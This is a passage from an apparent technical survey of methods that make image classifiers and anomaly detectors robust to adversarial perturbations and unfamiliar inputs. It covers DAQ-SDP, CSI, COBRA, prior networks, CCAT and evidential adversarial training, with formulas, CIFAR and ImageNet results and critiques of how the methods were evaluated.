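Later work separated learning good features from making them robust. Zhang, Tang and Cao (2024), in *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training via Diverse Augmented Queries and Self-Supervised Double Perturbation*, start from an earlier two-stage method called DecoupledACL. In the first stage, a network f₁ learns from clean images with an ordinary self-supervised loss. In the second, f₁ is frozen and a new network f₂ learns to imitate it under attack:

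$$L = -\,\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_2(x), f_1(x)\big) - \lambda\, \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_2(x^{\text{adv}}), f_2(x)\big)$$

The first term trains f₂ to give the clean cat image the same features as f₁. The second keeps the features of the attacked image close to those of the clean one. PGD is used to find the perturbation that moves f₂'s features furthest from f₁'s. The second stage needs no negative examples, since f₁ has already learned to separate cats from trucks. This stage takes about 100 passes through the data, compared with 1,000 adversarial passes for earlier methods.

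Zhang and colleagues extended this method in two ways and named the result DAQ-SDP. First, they added stronger alterations of the training images. Earlier studies had found that strong alterations help ordinary self-supervised learning but harm robustness. DAQ-SDP avoids this harm by using four sets of normalisation layers, one for each combination of mild or strong alteration with clean or attacked images. After training, it keeps only the set for mildly altered, attacked images. Second, late in training, DAQ-SDP perturbs the network's weights as well as the images, in the direction that worsens performance most. The network then has to perform well even when its weights change slightly, which should help it generalise.

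On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-34 and a linear layer, DAQ-SDP reached 84.6% clean accuracy and 49.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 82.5% and 48.0% for DecoupledACL. This AutoAttack gain disappeared on the smaller ResNet-18, where DAQ-SDP scored 45.1% and DecoupledACL 45.3%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a small network lacks the capacity to learn from the extra variety.

DAQ-SDP's accuracy was 58.6% under 20-step PGD, more than nine points higher than under AutoAttack. Kim and colleagues tested RoCL with PGD and attacks transferred from other networks, but not with AutoAttack, so RoCL's 40.3% probably overstates its robustness too. Neither method's main experiments cover OOD detection.

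### What happens to robustness after pre-training

The encoders above are usually trained further, which can change their robustness. Adversarial pre-training predates RoCL. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika reported in 2019 that adversarial training on a large labelled dataset, followed by adversarial fine-tuning on a smaller one, improves robust accuracy on the smaller one. Chen and co-authors did the same in 2020 with self-supervised tasks. Kim and colleagues quote Chen and co-authors' result for rotation prediction with a ResNet-50 as 85.7% clean and 50.4% robust accuracy. In their own experiments, Kim and colleagues got 84.0% and 46.8% with adversarial training from scratch.

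The benefit is less consistent than these two results suggest. Pre-training with RoCL before supervised adversarial training raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 46.8% to 50.6% but lowered that of a ResNet-18 from 44.5% to 40.8%. Keeping the contrastive loss during fine-tuning brought the ResNet-50 to 52.4% and the ResNet-18 to 49.7%. The loss may therefore help more when it is kept throughout training than when it is used only for pre-training. However, the ResNet-18's 91.3% accuracy on clean images with this second method looks odd, because the larger network reached only 84.7%.

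Most pre-trained encoders in use were not adversarially trained. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy compared seven such self-supervised encoders with a supervised one. They averaged accuracy over many attacks, some fitted to each image and others using one universal perturbation for the whole dataset. On ImageNet, the supervised network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 34.5% under attack, a relative loss of 55%. The accuracy of MoCoV3, a contrastive method, fell from 74.6% to 40.5%, a relative loss of 46%.

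Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised encoders are generally more robust on ImageNet, but the evidence depends on the measure of robustness. Five of the seven encoders lost a smaller share of their accuracy than the supervised network did, yet three of them had lower accuracy under attack than that network, including SimCLR at 32.1%.

The advantage carried over to other classification datasets under linear probing and narrowed considerably after fine-tuning. For attacks fitted to each image, the rank correlation between encoders' accuracy losses on ImageNet and on the new datasets was 0.79 with the encoders frozen and 0.12 after fine-tuning. For universal perturbations, it was 0.83 and 0.88 respectively. Fine-tuning thus appears to substantially change a network's response to image-specific attacks, while weakness to universal perturbations mostly persists.

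The ranking of pre-training methods can reverse depending on the attack and on whether the encoder is then frozen or fine-tuned. In a separate test using single-step FGSM, the supervised network lost the least accuracy of all eight when the encoders were frozen on CIFAR-10, 53%, and SwAV lost the most, 79%. After fine-tuning, the supervised network lost the most, 35%, while SwAV lost only 17%.

### Rotated copies as negatives

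OOD detection needs features that change when something about the image is unfamiliar. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) first showed that plain SimCLR is a decent detector. Their score multiplies an input's similarity to the nearest training image by the length of its vector z, since training tends to lengthen the vectors of familiar images. The score achieved a mean AUROC of 87.9% on the one-class CIFAR-10 test from the previous section.

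Their method, contrasting shifted instances (CSI), then adds rotated images to the batch and treats them as different images. For the upright cat, the positive is still its other upright copy, but the negatives now include the cat turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, along with the truck and the frog. The rotated cats stand in for unfamiliar images that closely resemble the training data. CSI also includes a rotation-prediction head. The contrastive part alone gave an AUROC of 91.6%, rotation prediction alone gave 88.6%, and both together gave 94.3%. The best rotation-based detector from Hendrycks and colleagues had reached 90.1% without outlier exposure.

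Tack and colleagues tried several alterations in both roles, starting from the baseline of 87.9%. The figures are mean AUROC in percent.

| Alteration | Added as a positive | Added as a negative |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 76.5 | 94.3 |
| Shuffled pieces | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Gaussian noise | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Blur | 88.0 | 89.2 |

Training the network to ignore rotation lowers detection performance by more than 11 points, while training it to notice rotation raises performance by more than 6. The best transformation to use as a negative depends on the data. Rotation barely changes many textures, so on a texture dataset, using it as the negative made detection worse than the baseline, and noise worked better.

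The method also works with class labels, by treating images of the same class at the same angle as positive pairs. On CIFAR-10, this classifier reached 94.8% accuracy and an AUROC of 90.5% for detecting CIFAR-100 images as out-of-distribution, compared with 93.0% and 85.8% for ordinary cross-entropy training. Sensitivity to rotation therefore did not reduce accuracy on clean images.

### One noisy cat under both losses

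The conflict with robustness training is easiest to see with noise. In the cat example, the first two copies have a similarity of 0.8. Suppose we add a third copy with some noise, and its similarity to the first is 0.7. RoCL would count a perturbed copy as a positive, while CSI with noise as its alteration would count it as a negative. The table shows both losses if the network changes so that the noisy copy's similarity to the first drops to 0.1 and everything else stays the same.

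| Role of the noisy cat | Loss at similarity 0.7 | Loss at similarity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, as in RoCL | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Negative, as in CSI | 0.89 | 0.62 |

The same change in the features raises one loss and lowers the other. Training a network on the sum of the two losses would produce a compromise that depends on each loss's weight, and the network would neither ignore the noise nor detect it reliably.

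Rotation causes a less direct clash. Turning the cat by 90 degrees changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, so no picture is both a slightly perturbed cat and a rotated one. In principle, a network could keep its features stable within the budget and still change them sharply for a rotation, but training with CSI alone doesn't produce such a network. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacking CSI's anomaly score with a budget of 4/255, half the usual size, reduced its AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 from 94.3% to 10.6%, far worse than guessing.

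### Adversarial pre-training for a detector

A natural way to seek both benefits is to pre-train a model against attacks and then build an OOD detector on it. *RODD* (Khalid, Esmaeili and colleagues, 2022) does this with ACL. After pre-training, it fine-tunes the encoder with labels and a last layer whose weights stay fixed at mutually perpendicular directions, one per class. Fine-tuning pulls the features of each class towards that class's direction, leaving a wide empty region between classes for unfamiliar images to fall into.

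The detector then computes the main direction U_l of each class's training features (their first singular vector) and scores an input by its smallest angle to any of them:

$$\delta(x) = \min_{l}\; \arccos\!\left(\frac{F(x)^{\top} U_l}{\|F(x)\|}\right)$$

An image of a cat might lie 10 degrees from the cat direction, and an image of a house number 60 degrees from the nearest class direction. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 1.8% for house numbers and 9.6% for scenes from Places. On CIFAR-100, mean AUROC over seven OOD sets was 88.1%, compared with 81.9% for VOS, a detector that trains on synthetic outliers. Some of these sets may be too easy. The seven include resized versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet, and Tack and colleagues found that widely used resized versions of LSUN and ImageNet contain artefacts from faulty resizing. When they corrected the LSUN images, CSI's AUROC dropped from 97.5% to 90.3%.

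RODD, whose "R" stands for "robust", was tested on noise, blur, snow and similar corruptions, not on adversarial perturbations, as the survey by Karunanayake and colleagues points out. It had only a modest effect on classification under these corruptions. With Gaussian noise, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 49.6%, against 46.5% for an ordinary network, and its accuracy on CIFAR-100 was slightly lower than the ordinary network's.

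When Khalid and colleagues corrupted the unfamiliar images, detection became essentially perfect. But when they added Gaussian noise to the familiar CIFAR-100 images instead, AUROC fell from 88.1% to 77.2% and FPR95 rose from 39.8% to 67.9%. Both results make sense if corruption moves features away from the class directions, which makes any image look less familiar. An attacker would choose a perturbation that moves an unfamiliar house number towards a class direction, so these results provide little evidence about detection under attack.

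RODD's clean accuracy also gives reason to doubt that its classifier would withstand PGD. It was 94.5% on CIFAR-10, the same as an ordinary network's, whereas most networks that withstand attacks at 8/255 lose several points. Khalid and colleagues let the encoder's weights change during fine-tuning, which may have removed much of the robustness that ACL had given it.

### Attacking the anomaly score during training

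Mirzaei and colleagues include the attack in the detector's training. Their method, COBRA, is for anomaly detection, where all training images are normal and have no class labels. COBRA has no classifier whose labels an attack could change, so it aims at robust OOD detection as defined earlier.

COBRA creates anomalies by distorting normal images. It applies at least two harsh alterations, such as shuffling pieces, pasting in patches, rotating or heavy blurring, in random order. Some distorted images could still pass as normal, so a filter checks each one. The filter combines a small network trained to recognise the alterations with a statistical model of that network's features on normal images. COBRA keeps a distorted image only if it falls among the least likely 5% under the statistical model, and otherwise distorts the original again.

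If the normal class is cars, the batch contains cars and distorted cars. Ordinary contrastive learning pushes every image away from every other one, including cars from other cars. Mirzaei and colleagues call two cars, or two distorted cars, a spurious negative pair. Such pairs also misdirect PGD, the attack used in training, because it can raise the loss by moving one car's features towards another car's. That would never fool a detector, so PGD should instead move the features towards those of the distorted cars.

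COBRA's loss therefore singles out the pair that certainly belongs apart, an image and its own distorted version, with vectors z and z⁻:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,\,z^{+})/\tau} - e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,\,z^{-})/\tau}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,\,z^{+})/\tau} + \sum_k e^{\mathrm{sim}(z,\,z_k)/\tau}}$$

The loss grows as the distorted car's features approach the real car's, because the numerator shrinks. The spurious pairs remain in the denominator but carry less relative weight. The full method adds a classifier that separates normal from distorted images, and it trains on 10-step PGD examples that raise the combined loss.

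The formula as printed fails when the distorted image is more similar to z than the positive is, because the numerator is then negative and its logarithm is undefined. Mirzaei and colleagues also write the new term separately, as the logarithm of a quantity that is always negative, yet they report results for training with that term alone. The code must compute something different, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the code.

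The evaluation attacks the anomaly score directly, trying to make normal images look anomalous and anomalies look normal. It uses 1,000 PGD steps from ten random starting points, with a perturbation budget of 4/255 for small images and 2/255 for large ones. This is a much harder test than the five-step attack on OSDN. Each cell below gives AUROC in percent, first on clean images and then under attack. MVTecAD contains photographs of industrial products with and without defects, and ZARND is an earlier detector with adversarial training.

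| Detector | MVTecAD | CIFAR-10, one class | Mean of ten other datasets* |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCore | 99.1 / 7.2 | 68.3 / 3.9 | 75.9 / 3.1 |
| CSI | 63.8 / 4.6 | 94.3 / 10.6 | 83.6 / 4.2 |
| ZARND | 71.6 / 30.1 | 89.7 / 56.0 | 80.4 / 39.7 |
| COBRA | 89.1 / 75.1 | 83.7 / 62.3 | 84.1 / 65.8 |

*CIFAR-10 is one of the ten.

An ablation on four datasets suggests that the synthetic anomalies matter more than COBRA's new loss. Without the anomalies, mean AUROC under attack was 41.3%. With them, it was 60.8% using an ordinary contrastive loss, 67.7% using COBRA's loss, and 71.0% when the classifier was added. Adversarial training also lowered mean AUROC on clean test images, which was 84.1%, compared with 90.7% when Mirzaei and colleagues trained the same pipeline on clean images only.

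In a few of the detailed results, COBRA's AUROC was higher under attack than on clean images. It rose from 60.7% to 84.9% for photographs of carpets and from 92.8% to 96.4% for handwritten digits. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so an effective attack should never improve detection. PGD evidently failed in these cases, and a better attack might lower other figures too. On CIFAR-10, two versions of AutoAttack gave 65.9% and 60.7%, close to the PGD result, which makes that result somewhat more credible.

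COBRA's results on near-OOD images depend heavily on the training set. When it was trained on all of CIFAR-10 without labels, its AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 as OOD was 76.0% on clean images and 63.3% under attack. With the datasets swapped, AUROC was 48.7% on clean images, slightly worse than guessing, and 27.5% under attack.

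## Training a network to report more doubt on perturbed and unfamiliar inputs

COBRA protects an anomaly detector, which has no class labels to predict. With a classifier, the trainer can also choose how confident the model should be on each kind of input. Ordinary and adversarial training both set a target of 100% for the correct class and no target for unfamiliar images. Several methods change these targets, and they differ most on perturbed images, where some lower the target confidence and others keep it unchanged.

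### A distribution over class probabilities

Prior networks are meant to tell a blurry pet from a house number even when both would get a softmax output of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog. Malinin and Gales (2019), in *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks*, train a network to output a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities π:

$$p(\pi;\alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_{c}\Gamma(\alpha_c)}\prod_{c}\pi_c^{\alpha_c-1}, \qquad \alpha_0=\sum_c \alpha_c$$

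The gamma functions Γ only scale the total probability to one. Each class c has a concentration α_c, and its average probability is α_c/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of all the concentrations. A larger α₀ clusters the distribution more tightly around these averages, so α₀ represents the network's certainty about the input's class probabilities.

This needs no new layers. If α_c is e raised to the logit z_c, the average probabilities are the softmax output. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged but multiplies the sum of the α_c values, so the sum contains information that the softmax output does not.

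Malinin and Gales split the uncertainty with an identity, in which H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$\underbrace{I[y,\pi]}_{\text{knowledge}} = \underbrace{H\big[\mathbb{E}[\pi]\big]}_{\text{total}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H[\pi]\big]}_{\text{data}}$$

The table works this out for three classes (cat, dog and truck) and a concentration of 100.

| Input | Target (cat, dog, truck) | Total | Data | Knowledge |
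|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a cat | (101, 1, 1) | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Blurry pet, equally likely cat or dog | (51, 51, 1) | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| House number | (1, 1, 1) | 1.10 | 0.83 | 0.27 |

A threshold on knowledge uncertainty accepts both pet images and rejects the house number image. The network needs unfamiliar images during training to learn the flat target (1, 1, 1), so Malinin and Gales add a dataset of outliers with its own loss term.

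### Why the direction of the divergence matters

Nobody can label a photograph with (51, 51, 1), so the training set gives each blurry pet photo a single label, cat or dog. The right target has to come from averaging over many such images, and whether it does depends on how the loss measures the gap between the network's distribution q and the target.

The usual measure of how much two distributions differ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL[p‖q], the average of log(p/q) over values drawn from p. It is not symmetric, so swapping p and q can change its value. Malinin and Gales's original prior networks, from 2018, used the forward divergence, which puts the target first. Their 2019 version uses the reverse, which puts the network's prediction first. For an image that is clearly a cat, both directions have the same optimum, with Dirichlet parameters (101, 1, 1).

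For the blurry pet, half the labels carry the target β^cat = (101, 1, 1) and half carry β^dog = (1, 101, 1). The average forward loss is

$$\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{Dir}(\beta^{\text{cat}})\|q]+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}[\mathrm{Dir}(\beta^{\text{dog}})\|q] = \mathrm{KL}\big[\tfrac12\mathrm{Dir}(\beta^{\text{cat}})+\tfrac12\mathrm{Dir}(\beta^{\text{dog}})\,\|\,q\big]+\text{const}$$

because q enters only through the average of −log q, and averaging over the two targets in turn is the same as averaging over their mixture. That mixture has one peak at "certainly a cat", another at "certainly a dog", and almost nothing between them. The forward divergence becomes very large if q is close to zero anywhere the mixture is not, so q has to stretch over both peaks. The best single Dirichlet distribution turns out to be about (0.28, 0.28, 0.17). Its total is 0.73, lower than the house number's 3, and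 its knowledge uncertainty is 0.62, more than twice the house number's. A detector trained this way would reject the blurry pet before the house number.

In the reverse direction, the loss averages the logarithms of the two targets instead of the targets themselves. The logarithm of a Dirichlet density is

$$\log \mathrm{Dir}(\pi;\beta)=\sum_k(\beta_k-1)\log\pi_k+\text{const}$$

This is linear in β apart from a constant that doesn't involve π, so averaging the logarithms averages the concentrations:

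$$\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}[q\|\mathrm{Dir}(\beta^{\text{cat}})]+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}[q\|\mathrm{Dir}(\beta^{\text{dog}})] = \mathrm{KL}\big[q\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(51,51,1)\big]+\text{const}$$

The optimum is a single peak halfway between cat and dog, with the full total of 103. Malinin and Gales also show that the reverse loss is approximately 100 times the ordinary cross-entropy plus terms that pull the total towards 103, which helps explain why it needs no separate classification loss. The forward divergence would be a sensible choice if the correct distribution for each image were available, but it causes problems when only labels are available.

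A test on synthetic data supports this. Malinin and Gales trained on three overlapping clusters of points, with outliers in a thin shell around them. With the forward loss, knowledge uncertainty was higher along the class boundaries than outside the data. With the reverse loss, it was low inside the data and high outside.

### Classification error and detection on photographs

An ordinary network had an error of 8.0% on CIFAR-10, and the forward loss nearly doubled it. The table gives error, followed by AUROC for three sets of unfamiliar images, all in percent. The ensemble consists of five ordinary networks.

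| Model | Error | House numbers | Scenes (LSUN) | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 6.6 | 89.5 | 93.2 | 90.3 |
| Prior network, forward | 14.7 | 97.8 | 91.6 | 92.4 |
| Prior network, reverse | 7.5 | 98.2 | 95.7 | 95.7 |

The comparison with the ensemble is uneven because the prior networks were trained with CIFAR-100 images as outliers and the ensemble was not. Training on CIFAR-100 also means it can't serve as the usual near-OOD test.

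When CIFAR-100 was the training set and TinyImageNet supplied the outliers, the reverse-trained prior network distinguished CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of only 57.8%, while the ensemble reached 76.5%. The same prior network scored 100.0% on LSUN scenes. Malinin and Gales attribute the failure on CIFAR-10 to the classifier and the choice of outliers, not to the loss. That is plausible, but it means the detector works well only when the training outliers resemble the unfamiliar inputs it later receives.

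### The correct class with a lower concentration

Prior networks can be trained on perturbed images much as they are on outliers. Malinin and Gales call this a generalisation of adversarial training. A perturbed image of a cat gets the target (2, 1, 1), so cat is still the most likely class, but the target's values total only 4. The knowledge uncertainty is 0.21, close to the house number's 0.27, so one threshold could in principle reject both. With ten classes, the target probability of the correct class is 92% on a clean image and 18% on a perturbed one.

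The loss has two terms:

$$L = L^{\text{reverse}}_{\text{clean}}(\beta=100)+\gamma\,L^{\text{reverse}}_{\text{perturbed}}(\beta=1)$$

In the CIFAR experiments, γ was 30. The training attack is a single FGSM step towards high concentration on a randomly chosen wrong class, and the step size varies from image to image. If a perturbation is too small for the network to distinguish the clean and perturbed versions of an image, the loss pulls its output for both towards a weighted average of the two targets. With γ at 30 and three classes, that average is about (5.2, 1, 1), so the network's output can become less concentrated on clean images too.

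To evade this defence, an attacker has to change the predicted label while keeping the uncertainty low. Malinin and Gales used an iterative attack with momentum to try to swap the probabilities of the two most likely classes and leave the rest of the output unchanged. The attack had a budget of 30 on the 0–255 scale, nearly four times the usual 8.

The joint success rate counts an attack only if it changes the label and also passes the detector. The detector's threshold was set so that this rate equals the share of clean images rejected, which makes 0.5 the worst possible value. After 1,000 attack steps on CIFAR-10, the rate was 0.25 for the prior network. It was 0.5 for an undefended network, an adversarially trained network, and versions of both that estimate uncertainty by randomly dropping units. The prior network's advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100.

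A rate of 0.25 still means rejecting a quarter of clean images and letting a quarter of attacks through. The true figure may well be worse. The detector uses knowledge uncertainty, which depends on the total concentration, but swapping probabilities constrains only the ratios between concentrations. Malinin and Gales also tried an attack that matched the concentrations, but set it aside because it was harder to optimise and succeeded less often. When an attack fails because its loss is hard to optimise, the failure is weak evidence that the defence works. An attack that lowered knowledge uncertainty directly might do better.

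The adversarially trained baseline was also weak, because it was trained on FGSM examples, and Mądry and colleagues had found that PGD can completely break networks trained that way. Malinin and Gales claim only that successful attacks take much more computation.

As with the rotation task, the results for unfamiliar images and for attacks come from different networks. One was trained with CIFAR-100 images as outliers and the other with perturbed images, though the formula allows training one network with both.

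### Fading the target towards uniform

The target can also depend on the size of the perturbation. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) addresses a weakness of ordinary adversarial training, which teaches the network to be highly confident everywhere within the perturbation budget. Attacks often succeed just beyond that budget. The network cannot sensibly remain confident in "cat" as the perturbation grows in every direction, because it will eventually reach other images, but it can keep giving a uniform output however large the perturbation becomes.

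Their method, CCAT, uses an ordinary softmax classifier and cross-entropy with this target:

$$\tilde y=\lambda\,\mathrm{onehot}(y)+(1-\lambda)\frac1K,\qquad \lambda=\left(1-\min\left(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

Here onehot(y) puts all the probability on the correct class, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10, which makes the target approach uniform very quickly as the perturbation grows. For a ten-class network and a perturbation at half the budget, λ is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.001. The target is then nearly uniform, with 0.1009 for the correct class and 0.0999 for each of the others. Even at a tenth of the budget, the correct class gets only 0.41. With ρ at 1, it would still get 0.55 at half the budget.

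Half of each batch is clean and half is perturbed. The training attack searches for the perturbation that maximises confidence in any wrong class, because a low-confidence error would fall below the threshold.

CCAT therefore rejects a perturbed image of a cat instead of labelling it "cat". Karunanayake and colleagues describe unified robustness broadly enough to include this behaviour, but their formula excludes it. A practical drawback is that an attacker who only wants the system to stop answering can succeed with a small perturbation.

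In return, CCAT gains accuracy on clean images. Suppose two inputs from different classes lie exactly ε apart, with 30% of the data at one and 70% at the other. An attack can move each input onto the other, so adversarial training pushes the classifier to predict both labels with full confidence at the same point. The best classifier under that loss misclassifies the rarer input, so its error is 30%. CCAT gives the correct label no weight at distance ε, which removes the conflict and reduces the error to zero.

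Stutz and colleagues set the threshold to accept 99% of correctly classified clean images. They then ran up to seven attacks, with many restarts, on each test image and counted an error if any attempt got a wrong label past the threshold. All the networks, including the baselines, could reject inputs. The table gives CIFAR-10 results in percent, and lower is better throughout. Clean error is measured before any rejection.

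| Training | Clean error | Pixel budget 0.03 | Pixel budget 0.06 | Total (Euclidean) change | Ten pixels changed | Attacked noise accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.7 | 83.3 |
| Adversarial training | 19.4 | 59.9 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 72.3 | 72.5 |
| TRADES (larger network) | 15.2 | 43.5 | 81.0 | 70.9 | 36.9 | 76.2 |
| CCAT | 10.1 | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 | 23.0 | 0.0 |

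These networks trained only on attacks with a budget of 0.03, just under 8/255. CCAT did worse than adversarial training at that budget, and both failed when it was doubled. CCAT did better against other kinds of perturbation. On a dataset of house numbers, CCAT did better throughout, with an error of 53.1% at the doubled budget, compared with 87.1% for adversarial training.

The last column is the closest to a test on unfamiliar inputs. Stutz and colleagues used PGD to raise the network's confidence in random noise. The adversarially trained network accepted most of this noise and the CCAT network accepted none, so CCAT's low confidence extends far from the data. Noise is an easy case, though. A detector based on distances between features accepted only 2.4% of the same noise, even though attacks on ordinary images got past it almost every time. The main experiments do not include clean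 photographs of unknown classes, so they don't show whether a CCAT network trained on CIFAR-10 would reject a CIFAR-100 image.

CCAT is also unusually hard to attack, which makes its error harder to measure. On house numbers, the best single run of any attack produced an error of 23.6%, and combining all 84 runs raised it to 39.1%. For a network trained half on clean and half on perturbed images, the same figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. The best run against CCAT missed many errors that other runs found, so a better attack may well find more.

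### Attacks aimed at the uncertainty

Prior networks are one of several Dirichlet-based models designed to signal when their predictions should not be trusted. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) tested whether four such models still do this under attack: PriorNet, the reverse-trained prior network; EvNet, an evidential network; PostNet, which estimates how densely training data surround an input; and DDNet, which learns to imitate an ensemble. Only PriorNet was trained on outliers.

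The tests used two kinds of PGD attack. A label attack tries to change the predicted class. An uncertainty attack instead changes the differential entropy, a measure of how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is, so that familiar images look unfamiliar or the reverse. Both attacks limit the Euclidean size of the change to the image to a set radius. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.5 is small. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it changes each value by about 2.3 on the 0–255 scale.

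The results below are areas under the precision–recall curve, in percent, for models trained on CIFAR-10. Unlike AUROC, this measure depends on the proportion of each kind of image in the test. Random guessing would score about 28% in the house-number columns, judging by the sizes of the two test sets, and about 50% in the columns for label attacks.

| Model | House numbers, no attack | House numbers attacked, radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10 attacked, radius 0.5 | Spotting label attacks, radius 0.5 | Spotting label attacks, radius 4 |
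|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 81.8 | 23.3 | 22.4 | 42.1 | 31.2 |
| PriorNet | 54.4 | 19.5 | 17.9 | 55.6 | 35.4 |
| DDNet | 82.8 | 20.8 | 28.9 | 57.3 | 31.4 |
| EvNet | 80.3 | 34.6 | 21.7 | 46.3 | 42.5 |

A small uncertainty attack thus reduces most of the detectors to guessing or worse. In the last two columns, the scores fall below 50% under the larger perturbation, so the models were more certain about the perturbed images than about the clean ones. This is more surprising, because label attacks do not target the uncertainty and a larger perturbation would be expected to be easier to spot. PGD pushes an image deep into the region of a wrong class, where the concentration is high. PostNet and DDNet detected the weaker FGSM attacks more easily.

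Kopetzki and colleagues also report that high certainty no longer indicates a correct prediction when inputs are attacked. For PostNet, the area under the curve used to measure this fell from 98.7% on clean images to 7.8% at an attack radius of 0.5. That drop probably overstates the problem. Judging by the scores, correct predictions count as the positive class, so the area falls when an attack leaves few of them, however well the uncertainty ranks the predictions.

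The PriorNet in these tests may have been a weak one. On clean images it scored 54.4% against house numbers, whereas Malinin and Gales report an AUROC of 98.2% for the same pair of datasets. The measures and uncertainty scores differ, but a detector with an AUROC that high would normally do far better than 54.4%. The other three models started from about 80% and also failed, so the main finding doesn't depend on PriorNet.

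Training against the attacks helped less than one might expect. Kopetzki and colleagues added perturbed images to the training set, made by attacking either the label or the differential entropy, and in a third version added random noise. They then evaluated the models with randomised smoothing, which scores many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority decision. A clear majority guarantees that no perturbation within some radius can change the result, whichever attack produced it.

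After training against label attacks, PriorNet correctly certified 99.8% of CIFAR-10 images as familiar and 0.0% of house numbers as unfamiliar at one noise level. At double that noise level, the figures were 0.0% and 100.0%. Noise moves the scores of all images together, so familiar and unfamiliar ones end up on the same side of the threshold. Training with random noise gave the best balance for most models, such as 63.3% and 93.4% for PostNet at the lower noise level, but no version did equally well on familiar and unfamiliar images. Some errors were also certified, so a house number mistaken for a familiar image is guaranteed to stay "familiar" however an attacker perturbs it within the radius.

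In the abstract of the published version, Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) report that adversarial training had a minor effect and that median smoothing, which takes the median score over noisy copies of the input, helped significantly. Smoothing is applied when the model is used, not through the training loss, and it requires many passes through a network whose advantage was needing only one.

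None of this directly refutes the target (2, 1, 1), because the three training procedures, as described, do not lower the concentration on perturbed images. But Kopetzki and colleagues object to the idea behind the target because they take human vision as the standard. A person who sees a slightly perturbed image of a cat is still sure it is a cat, so in their view a good model should give the correct label with its usual certainty. It should also keep recognising unfamiliar images as unfamiliar when someone perturbs them.

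### Keeping the evidence steady

Recent work on evidential networks follows that view. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) introduced these networks, which also output a Dirichlet distribution but are trained without outliers. Each concentration is one plus the non-negative evidence for its class, so an input that provides no evidence gets a flat distribution, with every concentration equal to one.

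One common version of the loss combines the cross-entropy of the average probabilities with a penalty on evidence for wrong classes:

$$L_{\text{EV}}=-\log\frac{\alpha_y}{\alpha_0}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big]$$

α̃ is α with the evidence for the correct class removed. The penalty is harmless for a clear image of a cat. For the blurry pet, it penalises evidence for "dog" when the label is cat and evidence for "cat" when the label is dog, so the evidence for both classes tends to fall and the output moves towards the one meant for unfamiliar inputs. The weight λ controls how far it moves and also affects robustness. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training of evidential networks is sensitive to the strength of this penalty and can become ineffective.

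*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) describes a more basic difficulty. Cross-entropy is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a network minimises it on average only by giving the true class probabilities. Theoretical work has shown that no such rule exists for learning a distribution over probabilities from labels. The total concentration therefore depends partly on the chosen loss. In a prior network, for example, the 100 is set by hand. Sournac and colleagues note that ranking inputs by uncertainty is still often useful.

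Their own method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), adds a term that penalises any change in the concentrations under attack:

$$L = L_{\text{EV}}(\alpha,y)+\beta\,D\big(\log\alpha,\;\log\alpha^{\text{adv}}\big)$$

D is a modified KL divergence, and PGD finds the perturbation that maximises it. Logarithms put the class probabilities and the total concentration on one scale. If no log-concentration changes by more than 0.1, the total changes by at most about 11% and each class probability by at most about 22%. If a clean image of a cat has concentrations (101, 1, 1), the target for its perturbed version is also (101, 1, 1), whereas the target would be (2, 1, 1) for a prior network and a uniform distribution for CCAT.

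Sournac and colleagues compared EV-AT with six other kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using the same wide network and four types of image augmentation. They scored uncertainty with AUGRC, which is, averaged over thresholds, the share of all images that the system both accepts and gets wrong. Lower is better. With basic augmentation, the results in percent were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | AUGRC, clean | AUGRC under AutoAttack |
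|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1 | 51.6 | 2.8 | 12.3 |
| TRADES with weight perturbation | 84.9 | 55.9 | 3.6 | 11.3 |
| IKL-AT | 85.0 | 56.2 | 3.5 | 11.3 |
| EV-AT | 88.2 | 55.4 | 2.2 | 10.7 |

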